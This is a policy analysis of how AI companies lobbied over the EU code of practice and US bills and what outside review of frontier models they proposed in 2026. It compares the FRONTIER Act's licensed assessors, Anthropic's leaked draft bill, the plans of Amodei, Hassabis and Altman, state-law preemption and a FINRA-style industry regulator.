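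After the Act passed, companies turned their attention to the code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from around a thousand participants. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big developers had their own workshops with these experts while other participants had less access.

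The drafts changed in ways that helped developers. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main risks developers should assess. By the third, in March 2025, illegal discrimination had moved to a list of further risks to consider. Civil rights groups saw this as a concession to the industry. However, a shorter list of main risks also limits official control over speech.

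The companies did not get everything they wanted. When the Commission published the final code in July 2025, Meta refused to sign, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. The published drafts don't show whether the companies that signed had won enough changes or had found the duties acceptable from the start.

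### How far can anyone prove influence?

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show which tactics companies use, but it favours the visible ones and rarely shows whether an official would have decided differently without them.

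A second approach is to study what companies formally send to regulators. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit a comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They removed short comments, copies and attachments, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698. They then counted the evidence each remaining comment cited.

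The comments gave little support to the common theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information nobody else can check. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to them.

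Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses rely on their status and experience instead of outside evidence. They say this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, which they think may be a way to delay regulation. This interpretation goes further than their data, because they counted sources without judging how good the sources were or what argument they supported. A company describing a test of its own model may have little to cite, but its comment could still be the most useful one an agency receives.

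They also could not test whether the comments influenced anyone, because many of the proposals had not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. Some earlier studies found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other groups. But Tran and colleagues also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to protect themselves in court, and then reject it. Comment files also omit private contacts such as Sacks's call to Trump.

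Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is better evidence than most, because the company listed the changes it wanted 23 days before Wiener announced his amendments. Brookings attributes the limit on enforcement to Anthropic's request. The cause of several other amendments is less certain. Calvin reported that startups, larger companies and open-source developers had also asked for changes, so Wiener might have made some of those amendments even if Anthropic had never written.

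## What kinds of outside review do AI companies accept?

In July 2024 Anthropic objected to California enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the federal government to be able to block a model before release. Other frontier developers have also become more open to outside review before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release.

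Some people still reject outside review, as David Sacks did in May when he opposed even voluntary testing. But the leading developers now argue mostly about who reviews a model, what standard it has to meet, who can block it, how fast this happens, and whether stricter state laws survive. These terms matter because "independent testing" can mean review by an agency that can stop a release or by an auditor whose advice the company may ignore.

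### What the companies proposed

Amodei modeled his June plan on the Federal Aviation Administration. Quartz (2026) reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to test for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay also called for investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

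Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted evaluators based inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This wait would hurt a leading lab more than a delay before release, because it would slow research as well as sales.

Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. The AI industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that Google had proposed a similar body in June. Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

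Altman proposed an American-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. This could influence foreign developers that American regulators can't reach, though a country that could build its own models would have less reason to join.

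OpenAI had also published a plan for domestic rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan's evaluator could not block a release, and that policymakers would still have to build much of what the plan needs to work.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Against what standard | Who can block | How fast | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
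| Amodei's aviation-style agency (June), with his November additions | Outside evaluators; from November, some based inside the labs | Tests for four catastrophic risks | The federal government; from November, risky training too | Power to block from the first day; from November, a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | National rules instead of a state patchwork |
| Hassabis's industry-funded body (July) | The body's own experts, under federal oversight | Standards the body writes | The body, if its reviews become mandatory | Voluntary reviews first; he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 | National rules instead of a state patchwork |
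| Altman's international forum | The forum, led by the United States | Safety standards the forum certifies | The forum, by limiting access to models and markets | Depends on other countries joining | National rules instead of a state patchwork |
| Anthropic's circulated bill (October) | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | None set for the evaluators' work | A federal judge, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; the court then sets the pace | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

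### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the public plan Amodei released in June. The company had been circulating the confidential text in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The draft let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from the developer's control, but not over automated AI research, the fourth risk in Amodei's plan.

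Critics compared Anthropic's leaked draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before the House. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that officials would find it much harder to stop a dangerous model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

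The draft let a lab pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock's objection, the most damaging one, is that this rule stops crude bribes but still lets a lab hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year. Factories in Gujarat could also choose their auditors, and those auditors missed most of the violations.

The requirement to go to court is easier to defend, since Anthropic had lost two models for 18 days because of one cabinet secretary's decision. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on overriding state law, which it called "not precise enough". Making that part more precise would not resolve the complaints about evaluators or blocking.

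### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the other two depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The bill counts a company together with its affiliates, so a developer can't avoid a tier by splitting itself up. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

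| Tier | Three-year totals | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report before or at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
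| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the spending tests as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The tests also cover some companies that state laws would miss, because a lab can spend billions long before it reaches California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. But a company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both tests, so one that spent $10 billion on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would face no audit.

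Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice when developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. If a later model matched today's most dangerous ones with a tenth of the computing power, Congress might have to pass a new law to cover it. Anthropic's June plan would have started at that lower level.

### What the auditors would check

An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. Illinois requires much the same, but under the FRONTIER Act the framework must also meet minimum requirements that Commerce sets, so it would be harder for a developer to pass by writing a lax one. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer may require the auditor to read the records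 on the premises or take no notes. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The largest developers face a harder review, in which the assessor must judge whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

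That is a cost-benefit test, and a permissive one if assessors take it literally. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. Few people would consider that risk acceptable. The assessor would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer has good reason to exaggerate. Commerce could tighten the test through its minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill does not require it to.

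### How Commerce would license assessors

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant for a licence would then submit a plan that describes its tests, its methods for judging a developer, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The plan would also explain how the applicant would get problems fixed and keep its methods up to date. Commerce could grant a licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

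The assessor can lose its licence if it departs from its plan, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. It can also lose the licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives assessors a strong reason to put warnings in writing, and perhaps to recommend more than is necessary. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed assessors from almost all liability for a catastrophe.

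The nonprofit Fathom supports having AI developers hire licensed firms to assess their systems, because Congress would set one public standard while competing firms improved the assessment methods. Competition could also make these firms more lenient, since a licence would set only a minimum quality and developers could still choose the most lenient licensed firm.

The bill offers a partial remedy by letting Commerce order another assessment to reproduce the first one's findings. But Commerce could choose never to order one, whereas Gujarat's reformed system included random checks.

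### What happens after a bad report

The assessor would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the assessor would have seven more days to say whether the response is adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the assessor would have to issue a supplementary report within a week.

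The bill would make it illegal for a company to deny access or lie about its response. It would not penalise a company merely for rejecting the assessor's advice, although Commerce would write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. No part of this cycle has to happen before a release, so a developer could publish a new model between two reports. Even the strictest tier therefore falls short of a licence.

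Only the Secretary of Commerce's emergency order could stop a model. The order can restrict training and internal use as well as public release, and it extends automatically to altered copies and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The penalty for violating it is up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

A company could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Before a final order, the company could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

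Ordinary reviews would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write its licensing rules. The largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after Commerce licensed one that could take a new client, probably mid-2028 at the earliest. The emergency power has no such delay, so for well over a year the government could suspend a model without an assessor's report.

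### Whether state laws survive

The bill's sponsors have changed their position on state law twice. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July overrode fewer state rules, but with no end date. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the override is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still pass general laws and laws to protect children.

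Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum, so they would override only weaker state rules. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours.

Many rules are harder to compare than deadlines. One state might require a public audit every year, while the federal law requires a more thorough assessment with parts of the report blacked out. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which of two such laws is more protective. If a judge decides, companies might not know for years which rules apply.

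The floor removes much of the bill's appeal for trade associations. Hendrix reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council had backed the June draft. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of CCIA said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening those protections (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler's suggestion might satisfy CCIA for a while, but under a floor any state could raise the standard again.

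### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, House records show. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill, and by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

The midterm elections gave Trahan less reason to wait for Obernolte. From January, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Her new version of the bill would also require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. She will have to reintroduce the bill in any case, because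 unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different law and discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking a release, so the government rather than the company would be at a disadvantage while the case was pending.

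The senators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Her position is closer to the mandatory government review that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want than to the House bill's use of private assessors. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Thune and Cruz will now lose control of the Senate floor and the Commerce Committee, so any agreement will depend more on Democrats.

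### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis's proposal depends on how well FINRA's structure would suit AI. Brokerage firms must join FINRA and pay for its work. FINRA writes binding rules for these firms, inspects them, and can punish or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can add to or delete its rules. A firm can appeal a FINRA decision to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

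Thomas defends the model partly on practical grounds. He says a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which a private body could pay but Congress does not let civil servants earn. The body would be independent because the president could not dismiss its board, whereas the White House removed one head of CAISI after four days. Congress has already used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

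He would also change FINRA's design to make capture harder. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single AI developer could threaten its budget. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. If the body failed to write a rule its federal supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write one itself.

Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as the independent ones. He wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule works against the rest of his plan because it would let companies reject anybody they expected to be strict. Congress took a similar risk when it let doctors run the PSROs, and review weakened whenever it would have cost hospitals money.

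The Cato Institute worries, conversely, that government would gradually take over. When Congress first regulated stock exchanges in 1934, it left them largely to govern themselves. An early SEC chairman compared federal power to a loaded shotgun kept "behind the door". In 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's control over the industry's rules and punishments, and the agency also used informal pressure. Cato expects an AI body to follow the same path, because a decision to block a model could cost a company billions of dollars.

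Its legal argument is stronger. Congress may not give a private body coercive power without real government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the lawsuit that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Supervision makes such a body lawful, but it also brings back the approvals and appeals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

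This objection is more serious for recalls than for reviews before release. A broker facing expulsion is already in business, so a quick expulsion damages that business immediately, while a slow one leaves customers exposed. If a model could not go on sale until it passed review, a slow appeal would be expensive for the developer but would not endanger the public. Cato concedes that some of the federal expansion was justified because self-regulation had left gaps. The history is therefore at least as good an argument for giving a new body a strong supervisor from the start as for not creating the body.

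Cato would instead create several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department. The government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. Keeping those powers public is sensible, but dividing the testing by subject suits general-purpose models poorly. The same model can write malware and give advice on biological viruses, so its developer would face several reviewers. No agency is an obvious fit for loss of control, and Cato would limit CAISI to setting common thresholds and minimum tests.

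The number of firms is the biggest difference between finance and AI. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without much effect on investors, and no single firm dominates its elections. An AI body might have five or six voting members, all important to the economy and several of them bitter rivals. Thomas expects the rivalry to help, since each company will want the others examined. It could also lead the companies to tacitly agree to pass one another's models.

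### Why would a company ask for review?

A company may support regulation because it worries about risk or because it wants a commercial advantage, and these motives would lead it to seek different terms. A worried company would accept limits on its own conduct, including costly ones, and want reviewers it cannot choose. A company seeking an advantage would ask for rules it already follows, resist anything that delays its own products, and try to avoid stricter laws in other jurisdictions.

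Amodei's June plan is more consistent with concern about safety than with commercial self-interest. He asked for a power to block releases, and Anthropic repeated the request after the government had taken its models offline. His plan also exempted developers with little revenue and modest research budgets, which a company trying to keep out startups would be unlikely to propose. The plan might still burden well-funded rivals that spend less on safety. The November plan would heavily burden any lab that uses its best model to build the next one, as Anthropic does.

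The October draft suggests the opposite. Fear of arbitrary officials can explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why evaluators needed no licence or why the bill overrode state audit laws. Wei and colleagues' experts said in 2024 that companies often supported regulation less in private than in public, and this draft was confidential. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been writing a bill that a Republican Congress could pass, in which case it gave up the reviewers' independence before anyone had publicly asked it to.

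OpenAI's evaluator, which could not block releases, is what a company would choose if it wanted outside scrutiny but also control of its release dates. Altman's forum would reward compliance with access to frontier models, which OpenAI sells. The motive behind Hassabis's plan is less clear, because voluntary reviews suit a developer that wants to avoid delay but are also the quickest way to start while Congress argues.

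All three chief executives wanted national rules instead of differing state laws, and commercial interest is a simpler explanation for this than concern about safety. A company worried mainly about catastrophe would have little reason to stop Illinois from demanding a better audit than Congress does, although complying with many different laws takes up safety staff's time. Trahan's rewrite keeps the outside assessors the executives say they want but drops the protection from stricter state laws, so it will test whether they support outside review without that protection.
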